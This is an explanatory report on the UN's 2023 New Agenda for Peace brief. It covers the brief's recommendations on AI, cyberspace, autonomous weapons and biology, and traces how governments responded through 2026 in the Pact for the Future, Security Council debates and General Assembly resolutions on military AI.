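# The UN's New Agenda for Peace (2023) and its recommendations on AI and emerging technology

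## What the brief asks governments to do about AI and emerging technology

*A New Agenda for Peace* is a policy brief, launched on 20 July 2023, in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out what he wanted governments to do about war and security. It was the ninth of eleven briefs he issued, at the invitation of member states, to help them prepare for the Summit of the Future in September 2024, according to a UN paper on the summit. Its recommendations fall under twelve "actions", which range from eliminating nuclear weapons to reforming the Security Council. Action 11 deals with new technology: cyberspace, outer space, autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence and biology.

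The brief's recommendations are not binding. Guterres offered them "for the consideration of Member States", and according to United Nations University's *The New Agenda for Peace*, a commentary from the UN's own research institute, the text has "no formal status within the General Assembly", where each of the 193 member states has one vote. Governments could take up his ideas or leave them out of the Pact for the Future, the document that they adopted at the summit. The brief's title recalls *An Agenda for Peace*, which an earlier Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, wrote in 1992, when the end of the cold war had made governments unusually willing to act together. Guterres admits that the unity of purpose of the early 1990s "has waned", and the commentary calls his text "more defensive" than the old one.

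UN officials asked every member state and more than 50 regional organisations for their views beforehand. According to an annex to the brief, 33 individual states (about one in six) sent written views, as did three groups of states and ten regional and other organisations. Civil society sent nearly 100 submissions, about twice as many as these states and organisations combined. Officials also met ambassadors from each of the UN's five regional groups, so governments that sent nothing in writing may still have given their views.

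### Nine recommendations in five groups

Action 11, "Prevent the weaponization of emerging domains and promote responsible innovation", spans paragraphs 72 to 78. Emerging domains are areas that armed conflict may spread into because of new technology. Most of the recommendations don't specify who should act, so "member states" in the table means governments in general.

| Area | Who must act | What they must produce | Deadline |
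|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace | Member states | A declaration that infrastructure essential to public services and society is off-limits to malicious cyberactivity | None |
| Cyberspace | Member states | An independent multilateral mechanism to hold states to account for malicious use of cyberspace; more capacity to prosecute terrorist attacks on such infrastructure | None |
| Outer space | Member states, through UN disarmament bodies | Norms, rules and principles on threats to space systems, then the launch of treaty negotiations | None |
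| Autonomous weapons | Member states | A treaty that bans systems which work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulates all others | 2026 |
| AI | Each member state | A national strategy on responsible AI | None ("urgently") |
| AI | Member states, with industry, academia, civil society and others | Norms, rules and principles for military AI | None |
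| AI | Member states | A global framework on the use of AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism | None |
| Biology | Member states, with the UN system | Identification of new biological risks, better preparedness, and options for prevention and response | None |
| Biology | Member states; parties to the biological and chemical weapons conventions | Norms and research guidelines on military technologies that enhance or degrade human abilities; a look at what advances in neurobiology mean for the two conventions | None |

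These tasks vary widely in difficulty and clarity. Governments could adopt the declaration on infrastructure quickly if they agreed on it. The accountability mechanism would need someone to decide which state was behind an attack, but Guterres doesn't specify who that would be, what evidence they would need or what would follow from a finding. On outer space, he asks states only to work out norms and then start treaty negotiations. The last of the biology tasks, to "explore" the implications of new science, has no clear endpoint.

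The commentator at United Nations University saw all the recommendations as following one formula, "norm + rule + (some) teeth". The formula fits the cyberspace recommendations quite well, with the declaration as the norm and the accountability mechanism as the teeth. It fits the AI recommendations badly, because Guterres asks for norms on military AI but does not propose anyone to check whether armies follow them.

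Guterres asked states to "conclude" a treaty by 2026 on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. This is the only recommendation with a deadline. On 24 November 2026 he was still calling for negotiations to begin, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Three days earlier, a conference in Geneva had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ABC article gives 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations rather than concluding them, which understates how far states missed the original deadline.

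### The three recommendations on AI

Three of the nine recommendations name artificial intelligence. In the first, the brief calls on governments to "urgently develop national strategies on responsible design, development and use of artificial intelligence". Each strategy must be consistent with the state's obligations under human rights law and international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies may fight.

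The brief's recommendation on national strategies covers AI in general, including its use in tax offices and hospitals. It addresses military use only through its reference to humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. People often shorten the recommendation to a call for strategies on military AI. Guterres came close to doing so in his launch speech, *Launching New Agenda for Peace Policy Brief* (2023), when he spoke of national strategies "to mitigate the peace and security implications" of AI.

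The reference to humanitarian law is also the demanding part. Two days before the launch, in his *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres said that almost every government was already working on an AI strategy. If any strategy counts, most governments were already partway to doing what the brief asks. A fairer test is whether the strategy, or a companion document from the defence ministry, deals with how the armed forces may use AI. A strategy that leaves out the armed forces could be called "consistent" with humanitarian law because it contradicts none of it, but that reading would make the reference pointless.

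The second recommendation concerns military AI, which means any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to choosing targets, so it covers much more than autonomous weapons. Guterres wants states to develop "norms, rules and principles" for the design, development and use of military AI "through a multilateral process" that also engages industry, academia, civil society and others. He doesn't call for a treaty, and norms, which are shared expectations of how states should behave, need not be legally binding. He also doesn't name a forum, so it is debatable whether the General Assembly's later resolutions on military AI amount to the process he had in mind.

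In the third recommendation, Guterres asks states to agree on a global framework for using AI and other data-driven technology against terrorism. He describes its purpose as "regulating and strengthening oversight mechanisms", which is clumsy because it literally calls for regulating the oversight mechanisms. Guterres presumably meant regulating the technology and strengthening its oversight. Under either reading, the framework would apply to governments' counter-terrorism work, such as their use of face recognition or software that flags suspicious travellers. It would not restrain terrorists' own use of AI, which Guterres treats as a serious concern elsewhere in the brief.

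The brief raises the idea of a new international body for AI in the text of paragraph 76, but not in its recommendations. The paragraph urges states to develop a "tailored approach" to governing AI, which should include "the possible creation of a new global body" to reduce the risks to peace and security while using the benefits for development. The wording combines a firm "should" with a tentative "possible". Guterres had sounded keener in the Security Council on 18 July, when he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and said that it could "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". But when he listed what the brief would recommend on AI later in that speech, he gave the three items above and left the entity out. At the launch he again welcomed calls "to consider" one. A government can therefore carry out every AI recommendation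 in the brief and still oppose a new body.

It is also unclear what the body would do. Guterres names three models with different jobs, and doesn't choose between them: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science. His remarks in the Council weaken the case for an inspection body. He said that powerful AI models are already available to the public, that private companies lead the field, and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can travel the world "leaving very little trace". It is also much less obvious what inspectors would measure in AI than in nuclear facilities, where they can weigh uranium.

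At the same meeting, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that there were no standards or even best practices for testing the most advanced systems for misuse and safety. Regulation that started from "grand policy ideas" without good measurement would fail, he said, according to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). None of the brief's three AI recommendations includes testing, but by November 2026 Guterres was calling for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier AI, Xinhua reported.

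On 18 July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also urged states to agree that human control over nuclear weapons is essential and that they should never withdraw it. This request is not in the brief, and he introduced it as coming "in addition to the recommendations of the New Agenda for Peace". Action 11 mentions nuclear weapons only in passing, as one of the threats with which new technologies may combine.

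The brief recommends that governments declare essential infrastructure "off-limits to malicious cyberactivity", whether the attacker is a state or not. Neither that recommendation nor the paragraph introducing it mentions AI. Guterres made the connection in his Security Council speech, where he said that "AI-enabled cyberattacks are already targeting critical infrastructure" and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations, but gave no examples. The speech is the source of another common misreading, that the brief asks governments to protect power stations and hospitals from AI. The brief's wording is more useful because it covers all malicious cyberactivity, so nobody has to prove whether an attack came from an AI agent or a person using a stolen password.

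### Why Guterres wanted new rules

The New Agenda for Peace begins its argument about technology by noting that people have always turned useful inventions to war, "from sharpened stones to atom splitting". Paragraph 17 then lists what had changed by 2023. Malicious uses of digital technology had grown in scale and severity. Armed drones had spread to states and terrorist groups, which often used them against civilian targets, including critical infrastructure. Advances in the life sciences might one day let individuals cause death on a global scale.

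The New Agenda for Peace is vaguer about AI. It says that developments in AI and quantum technology are "exposing the insufficiency of existing governance frameworks", and that the potential for harm is unpredictable. It cites an earlier UN report for the rise in digital attacks, but no incident, figure or study for AI. Events have since provided some of the missing evidence. By November 2026, UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) stated as background that AI was "already assisting in targeting".

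Paragraph 76 gives more specific reasons for governing AI. AI is spreading into civilian and military uses at once, it scales up quickly, outsiders can't easily see how it works, and it changes faster than governments do. The overlap between civilian and military uses is probably why the recommendation on national strategies covers all AI. A rule for armies alone would not cover software that a company wrote for a peaceful purpose and an army later bought.

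Guterres's most frequent concern is how easy new technology is to obtain. He mentions terrorists in his paragraphs on drones, social media, cyberspace and dangerous pathogens, and in paragraph 72 he calls their access to new technology "a major threat". The same paragraph raises concerns about human rights, privacy, accuracy, reliability, human control and bias. Paragraph 18 covers software that spreads and distorts information, and social media companies that put profit ahead of their users' safety. None of the nine recommendations deals with false information, even though Guterres had published a separate policy brief on the subject the month before.

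Guterres also writes, in a passage on solidarity (paragraph 34), that steps against the weaponisation of technology must not "restrict access for countries of the global South" to its potential benefits for their development. This is a real risk because so much of the technology has both civilian and military uses. An export control that keeps an advanced chip or a piece of laboratory equipment away from an army can also keep it away from a university. But Guterres never turns the warning into a recommendation. Action 11 doesn't cover who should share what with whom, or how governments should check the effects of their controls on poorer countries.

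## How member states received the proposals

Governments first responded to the AI recommendations on 18 July 2023, two days before the brief came out, when Guterres summarised them at the Security Council's first debate on AI. The members had heard only a few sentences of summary and had presumably brought prepared speeches, so the debate is a better guide to what their governments already wanted than to what they thought of the brief.

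Only four of the fifteen members mentioned the New Agenda for Peace, according to the UN Security Council's record. Ecuador welcomed the recommendations and went further than Guterres, calling ethical principles "indispensable but not sufficient" and seeking a legally binding international framework for AI. Ghana supported the Secretary-General's efforts. France and Switzerland looked forward to the brief but did not comment on specific recommendations.

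Other states were sympathetic but less specific. The United Arab Emirates urged states to follow Guterres's lead and agree on rules "before it is too late", but also warned against overregulation. Mozambique wanted a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. China's representative was noncommittal, saying that many of Guterres's proposals "deserve our study". He wanted the UN to play the central coordinating role, but wanted each country to build a system of AI governance that suited its "national conditions". He opposed "exclusive clubs" and accused some developed countries of obstructing other countries' technology. Guterres shared part of that worry and had warned about access for the global South.

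The United States did not mention the brief. Its representative instead encouraged every member state to endorse an American political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Guterres also wanted norms, but he was asking states to write the text together.

The recommendation on counter-terrorism drew almost no response. Only Malta raised the human rights risks of governments using AI in counter-terrorism. China, Ecuador and Gabon were worried about a separate problem, terrorists using AI. The lack of response suggests that no Council member was actively promoting the framework, though it is not evidence of opposition, since short speeches leave out most topics.

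### Russia's objections

Russia, the last speaker, objected most. Its representative questioned whether the Council was the right venue, since he saw no concrete argument linking AI to international security. He said that a scientific discussion had to come first and was "likely to take years". He told the Council that he had asked an AI system whether AI threatened peace and that its answer supported his view. The answer he read out did not really support it, since it listed powerful cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats.

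Russia's more serious objection was to "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and the imposition of one country's rules on another. It would accept universal agreements only if sovereign states reached them on an equal footing. No other member in the debate directly addressed the new UN entity that Guterres had welcomed. Gabon came closest, calling for the UN to develop a regulatory framework with "appropriate control mechanisms".

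### What survived in the Pact for the Future

Member states responded collectively on 22 September 2024 by adopting the Pact for the Future. The table compares the Pact with the nine recommendations in Action 11 of the New Agenda.

| What Guterres recommended | What states agreed in the Pact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declare essential infrastructure off-limits to malicious cyberactivity | Protection of critical infrastructure, but no such declaration | Weakened |
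| A mechanism to hold states to account in cyberspace | No mechanism | Dropped |
| Norms on threats to space systems, then treaty negotiations | Further measures and "appropriate" negotiations to prevent an arms race in space | Weakened |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 | Urgent discussions aimed at an instrument of a kind still to be decided, with no deadline | Weakened |
| National strategies on responsible AI | No such request in the chapter on peace and security | Dropped |
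| Norms, rules and principles for military AI | A promise to "continue to assess" its risks and possible opportunities | Weakened |
| A global framework on AI in counter-terrorism | No framework | Dropped |
| Identification of biological risks and better preparedness | Better ways to anticipate, prevent and prepare for biological risks | Mostly kept |
| Norms on technologies that enhance or degrade soldiers' abilities | No norms | Dropped |

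The change on military AI matters most here. Instead of developing norms, states agreed to "continue to assess" the risks. A government can take part in an assessment for years without accepting any limit on its armed forces, and the word "continue" implies that states were already doing this work. They kept the Secretary-General's idea of involving people outside government by agreeing to consult "relevant stakeholders".

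A consensus text is poor evidence of how many governments support an idea. Negotiators remove language until no state objects strongly enough to block the text, so the wording reflects the most reluctant states more than the typical one. Most governments may well have wanted norms on military AI when the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. The Pact shows only that they could not get every state to agree to write them, or did not think it worth pressing the others to do so.

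On the day the Pact for the Future was adopted, Russia proposed an amendment under which the UN would not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the General Assembly take no action on the amendment. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. The result shows that very few states wanted to reopen the Pact, but it reveals little about their views on AI, because the amendment concerned sovereignty in general and the vote was on a procedural motion.

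Few member states cited the brief in later Security Council debates. In December 2024, Guyana, Sierra Leone and Switzerland were the only three of the Council's fifteen members to mention it. Guyana's representative quoted its warning about weak governance of AI, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Switzerland had worked together that year to press the Council to carry out the whole brief. In September 2025, 26 states spoke on the first day of another Council debate, and only Cambodia named the brief, judging by the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. None of the five permanent members cited it in either debate, though several used similar language about human control and international law.

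### From a new UN body to a panel and a dialogue

The idea of a new global body fared better than most of the formal recommendations, though in a reduced form. In July 2023, Guterres had announced an expert advisory body to set out the options. Its final report, in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and a network to help poorer countries, among other things. The report did not recommend an international AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but it left open the possibility if the risks grew more serious.

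In the Global Digital Compact, a technology agreement annexed to the Pact for the Future, governments took up two of the proposals. They promised to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to begin a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. The Panel gathers evidence so that all countries can work from the same facts, and the Dialogue lets every country join the discussion.

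The Panel follows the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the least intrusive of the three models Guterres named in 2023. Ecuador's foreign minister had called that comparison "an interesting one" in December 2024. Neither new institution can inspect laboratories or set technical standards, powers that the other two models would have allowed.

The Assembly's founding resolution also limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, so questions about how armies use it have to be taken up elsewhere. The brief had raised the idea of a global body partly to reduce AI's risks to peace and security, so states left out the uses most relevant to that aim. The exclusion may have made agreement easier, since governments could join without opening their military programmes to discussion.

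Algeria seemed dissatisfied with that division. In September 2025 its foreign minister told the Council that the Dialogue could not achieve its purposes unless it dealt with three concerns, including the need for clear rules on AI "in the military and security domains". The resolution adopted a month earlier did not allow the Dialogue to deal with military AI.

Support for the two institutions was otherwise broad. China, France, Guyana, Pakistan, Panama and Russia all welcomed them in the same debate. Russia's approval is consistent with its 2023 speech, since neither the panel nor the dialogue involves oversight. Cambodia still wanted a dedicated AI body under the Secretary-General "in line with the new agenda for peace", and China proposed a separate global organisation for cooperation on AI. Guterres also still wanted something stronger, and in November 2026 he called for a multilateral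 framework for managing AI risks, "backed by credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua.

### Whether the Security Council should deal with AI

The Security Council cannot avoid AI entirely, because armies already use it in the wars on the Council's agenda. Governments disagree about whether the Council should also make rules for AI. The case for a larger role is that the Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which the General Assembly cannot do on these questions, and that it has dealt with new threats before. Morocco suggested in 2025 that the Council could use its resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, as a model for keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. Poland's president wanted the Council to lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and to enforce limits on the use of AI against people.

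In December 2024, Switzerland's representative also argued that the countries at the forefront of AI development sit on the Council and so bear a special responsibility. But their membership makes it harder for the Council to set rules, because the United States and China lead in AI and can each veto any text that would restrain their own armed forces. The Council seems much more likely to adopt a rule against terrorists than one against its permanent members.

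Brazil said in 2023 that it preferred the General Assembly for long-term discussion of AI because every state belongs to it. Its representative said that AI had developed mostly as a civilian technology and that the Security Council should take care "not to overly securitize the topic". The concern was that a body that deals with threats would tend to treat AI as one and neglect its uses in medicine or farming. Ghana also argued that principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council". This objection is strong, but it applies better to general rules than to a particular war in which AI selects targets.

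Russia's version of the argument has changed only in part. In September 2025 its representative accepted that an uncontrolled AI race could, like the arms race, threaten humanity's future. But, much as Russia had in 2023, he found it difficult to see how AI as a general topic fitted the Council's mandate. He also objected, as a point of equal importance, that Western states were overrepresented on the Council and might impose rules that preserved their technological lead. That concern is fair for a country without a veto, but less convincing from Russia, which can block any resolution that the Council's Western members propose.

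Russia also argued that the Council would duplicate the work of specialised forums. It wanted military AI discussed in the UN Disarmament Commission and the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, and cyberattacks involving AI discussed in the General Assembly's new mechanism on cybersecurity. These forums are more inclusive than the Council, but they are slow. In December 2024, Russia's representative pointed out that the Geneva group had not yet agreed on basic terminology, and concluded that rules on responsible behaviour were premature. Supporters of early rules could cite the same fact as a reason to try another forum.

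In 2025, Slovenia proposed a more modest role for the Council, with regular briefings from the Secretary-General on how AI affects international security. Analysts at the Stimson Center, an American think tank, thought this might be a practical approach. The Council has since moved slightly in that direction. Its informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November 2026, UN News reported. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, had suggested at the first debate, more than three years earlier, that the Council set up a working group on AI.

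### How positions moved after 2024

The United States changed its position the most. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the Council's debate and said its members should use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". That was a bigger role for the Council than Guterres had proposed in the brief. Nine months later, under President Trump, the White House official Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Stimson Center quoted him.

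Kratsios accepted some limits on military AI, saying that American national security systems would meet the standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency in US law. But he offered no international process to replace the one Blinken had wanted. He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endangered progress, and he promoted exports of American AI to allies. The reversal is a good reason not to treat a speech as a lasting national commitment, especially one given weeks before a change of government, as Blinken's was.

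China's position changed much less. It supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN in 2023 and wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI in 2024. In 2025 its vice foreign minister called the Council's part in global AI governance "indispensable", while Russia still wanted the subject handled elsewhere. Favouring the UN benefits China, which can find support there among developing countries that resent Western controls on technology. China's support may still be sincere, but it did not say in any of these speeches which limits it would accept on its own military.

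Some smaller states became more specific about binding law. In 2023, Mozambique had called for a treaty if there was evidence of existential risk. At a meeting in December 2024, it asked for legally binding standards on AI in armed conflict, and Algeria called for a binding framework against military uses of AI that violate international law. Both requests went further than the New Agenda for Peace, which had not asked for a treaty on military AI in general.

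In September 2026 the Council heard from executives of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described the heads of major AI firms as pleading with the UN to set controls on the technology. The United States again rejected international controls, though some American companies were by then asking for them. China was "not opposed to international oversight" within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

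The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in a debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, again called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). He wanted AI to stay under human control, and he warned governments against stretching national security to justify technological barriers. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts at UN* (2026) reported that India called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict. Few governments would disagree with that in principle, but how much oversight a commander needs when software proposes hundreds of targets is a harder question.

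A vote the next day showed the divisions more clearly. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). About two-fifths of the UN's 193 members voted in favour. The United States and the European Union had objected. In 2024, by contrast, the Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one introduced by the United States and the other by China.

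The vote is an imperfect measure of support for a UN role in AI. France had called the UN an "irreplaceable framework" in 2023 and had pressed in 2025 for the rapid launch of the Panel and the Dialogue. European governments may therefore have objected to this text rather than to UN discussions of AI. The draft covered only non-military uses, so the vote did not measure support for the norms on military AI that Guterres had requested.

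## National strategies and shared rules for military AI

In the New Agenda for Peace, Guterres asked governments to write national AI strategies, agree on norms for military AI and build a global framework for AI in counter-terrorism. Governments have worked hardest on the norms, partly through talks that began before the brief was published, and have done very little about the framework. Progress on strategies is the hardest to judge, because a government can publish a strategy that barely covers its armed forces.

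### What a national strategy has to contain

Under the brief, a national strategy should cover the design, development and use of AI and be consistent with human rights law and humanitarian law. Guterres did not specify how to do this, but member states have since supplied some of the detail. The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), lists the stages in the life of a military AI system, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. The list includes procurement, which matters because armies buy much of their AI from companies that have already chosen the training data by the time an officer uses the system.

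States gave more detail in the submissions that Guterres summarised in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025). Several stressed that governments should review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. Others wanted testing throughout a system's life, training for the people who operate it and a responsible chain of human command. A national strategy that reflected these views would name who does the legal review, what tests a system must pass and who answers for its mistakes. It would also cover human rights, such as the privacy of people whose data the armed forces use to train a system.

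A government can put these rules in a separate defence strategy or in a section of its general AI strategy. A separate document is usually better for applying the law of war, since the defence ministry writes it and can give orders to the people who must follow it. But a defence strategy may not cover civilian software until an army buys it. A general strategy can cover it from the start, though the ministry in charge may care mostly about economic growth and leave out the armed forces. The safest choice is probably to write both and have each refer to the other.

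UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published draft guidelines in 2024 for governments that want to write a strategy on AI in security and defence. Many governments seem to need the help. Only 31 member states sent Guterres their views on military AI by the April 2025 deadline, and Egypt was the only African state among them. A year earlier, 73 states had sent views on autonomous weapons. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) take the gap as a sign that states have more capacity or more developed positions on autonomous weapons. Some governments may have lacked the staff to reply twice.

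Argentina's reply is short enough to check against each point of the test. It is a summary of policy, not a full strategy, so the table shows only how well a strategy with the same content would meet the test.

| Part of the test | What Argentina told the UN | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | No separate mention | No, unless "development" includes design |
| Development and use | Both must respect humanitarian law and human rights | Yes, as a principle |
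| Human control | Humans must keep control over "critical decision-making" at all times | Partly, since "critical" has no definition |
| Checks | A call for "verifiable safeguards" | No, since it names none |

Nearly everything in Argentina's reply is consistent with humanitarian law, but it doesn't explain what an officer should do before switching a system on. Argentina also wants "a clear distinction" between lethal and non-lethal uses, and counts help with processing intelligence as non-lethal. This distinction is difficult to draw because software that sorts drone footage doesn't kill anyone directly, but if it produces a list of suspected fighters and a commander attacks them, it has shaped the most serious decision in the process. A strategy that strictly controlled only "lethal" systems might not cover such software.

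The United States clearly has policies on military AI, but it is harder to tell whether they are good. Its *Explanation of vote*, a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025, called the country the "gold standard" for using AI. As evidence, the delegation said that the American military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and the first to adopt ethical principles for AI. Those date from 2012 and 2020, so the 2023 brief did not prompt them, and adopting policies first is weak evidence of their quality. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that American forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. To judge American policy by the brief's test, an outsider would want to know how long officers had to check each suggestion, how often they rejected one and what happened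 after errors.

It's hard to credit the New Agenda for Peace with many national strategies, because NATO had already adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and before Guterres recommended that governments write strategies, he had said that almost every government was working on one.

### Three routes to shared norms

Governments have pursued norms for military AI in three ways. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States wrote a political declaration and invited other states to endorse it. Governments then took up the issue in the UN General Assembly.

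| Route | What states have joined or supported | Notable absences or opponents |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits (2023, 2024, 2026) | About 60 states endorsed the 2024 text; 35 of the 85 at the 2026 summit endorsed that year's | China and Russia in 2024; China, Russia and the United States in 2026 |
| US-led political declaration (2023) | 58 states by late 2024 | China and Russia |
| General Assembly resolution 80/58 (2025) | 167 votes in favour | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against |

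The number of states that endorsed the American declaration is not really comparable with the much higher number that voted for General Assembly resolution 80/58. States that endorse the declaration accept a list of practices for their own armed forces, such as legal reviews and testing, while those that voted for the resolution mostly agreed to three days of talks. The resolution's higher total partly reflects this smaller commitment.

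The fullest text is the REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action, which came out of the summits. It lists AI-enabled weapons, software that supports combat decisions, and AI in cyber operations among the uses that deserve most attention. It provides that humans remain responsible for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. On nuclear weapons, it calls human control and involvement "especially crucial" for every action critical to a decision on their use. It also includes national strategies among the things whose importance states should "stress".

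These are norms, but undemanding ones. In most of its twenty paragraphs, the Blueprint invites participants to affirm, recognise or stress something. They "commit" only to more discussion, dialogue and cooperation. One paragraph adds that efforts on responsible AI should not hamper military research. A defence ministry could endorse the whole text without changing anything it does.

The REAIM summits fit one half of the brief's recommendation well because they include industry, academia and civil society, as Guterres wanted. An expert commission set up by the first summit spent 18 months on a report, *Responsible by Design*, which it published in September 2025, according to HCSS, the Dutch think tank that served as its secretariat. The summits fit the other half less well, and some states complained to the UN that such initiatives leave out the views of many countries and could split the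 work among too many forums. The complaint is fair, though an open forum also does little for the excluded countries if its members can't agree on anything.

The summits and the American declaration were underway before the brief. In October 2022 the Dutch ambassador for disarmament called AI "the next frontier in arms control" (den Bosch, 2022, *Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*). The first REAIM summit met in The Hague in February 2023, five months before the brief, and American diplomats were promoting their declaration before Guterres launched the brief.

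The brief is more likely to have influenced the General Assembly, since the Assembly took up military AI only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). But the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, also sponsored the Assembly's resolutions, which look more like an extension of their own project. Resolution 79/239 took note of the Pact for the Future and of the Security Council's first AI debate, where Guterres had previewed his recommendations, but it did not cite the brief. At most, the brief helped make the UN seem a natural place for a discussion the two countries had already begun.

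### What the General Assembly has done

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 5 abstentions. Its main principle is that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life of a military AI system. That is close to circular, but it rules out the argument that AI is too new for existing law to cover. Four of the nine operative paragraphs only "encourage" states or UN bodies to act. The only substantial task the resolution assigned was for Guterres to collect views and report back.

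The Secretary-General's June 2025 report, A/80/78, shows that states disagreed about what he had asked for. Several called for "norms, rules and principles", the phrase used in the New Agenda for Peace. Several others opposed the concept of norms for responsible use because it "did not enjoy consensus", a strange argument, since their own opposition is part of the reason there was no consensus. Some states wanted a legally binding framework, and others saw no need for new law at present. One compromise suggestion was to write norms first and turn them into legal commitments later.

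States also disagreed about human control. Many wanted it at all times, and some used the term "meaningful human control", which is common in debates on autonomous weapons. Others replied that nobody had defined the term well enough and that it could restrict legitimate research or military use. They have a point about the definition. An officer who approves a target after ten seconds and one who studies it for an hour both exercise some control, and the term doesn't specify how much is enough. The usual remedy is to define the term, but that would require the sort of negotiation that some of the same states may not want.

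The third dispute was over where to hold the talks. Various states proposed the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, the UN Disarmament Commission, the Conference on Disarmament, the Security Council or a new working group open to every country. Critics of the Geneva group pointed out that it has a specific mandate and that not all states are members. Another view was that any new UN process would be inappropriate for now. The UN summary uses "some" and "several" without naming the states, so it is hard to tell how many held each view.

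Guterres sided with those who wanted a new process on military AI, recommending that states take "concrete steps" towards one that was dedicated and inclusive. This was more specific than his 2023 brief, which had named no forum.

The General Assembly gave the Secretary-General a small part of what he had asked for. On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/58, which called for a single three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs noted that it was to follow the meeting with a factual summary for the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. When the sponsors presented the text, the Dutch representative said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing national approaches, according to a United Nations transcript. The sponsors presumably kept the meeting modest so that both groups would support it.

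The vote was 167 to 5, with Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstaining. Burundi, Israel and the United States joined North Korea and Russia in voting against. The American vote was the big change, since the United States had supported the 2024 resolution (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation said that the new text risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime with centralised control over AI and American forces. It called any attempt to settle the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty.

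This claim badly exaggerates resolution 80/58, which provides for three days of informal talks with no power to control anyone. It is more plausible as a prediction, because some participants want binding rules and Guterres had asked for a lasting process. But the United States could have attended, argued against such rules and refused to sign anything that came out. The United States also said that it welcomed engagement with other nations outside the UN, but this is harder to believe because it did not endorse the REAIM text in Spain in February 2026.

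Russia had already told the Security Council that rules on responsible behaviour were premature. It still took part in the Geneva meeting, which the United States did not attend.

On the same day as resolution 80/58, the Assembly adopted a separate text demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and France, Britain, Russia and the United States voted no, according to the United Nations. Guterres's report refers to a commitment by certain nuclear powers to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. A government can hold that position and still refuse to let the Assembly make demands about its nuclear forces, so a no vote doesn't show that it wants machines to launch missiles. The vote does show that agreement is much harder when a resolution concerns specific weapons that particular states own.

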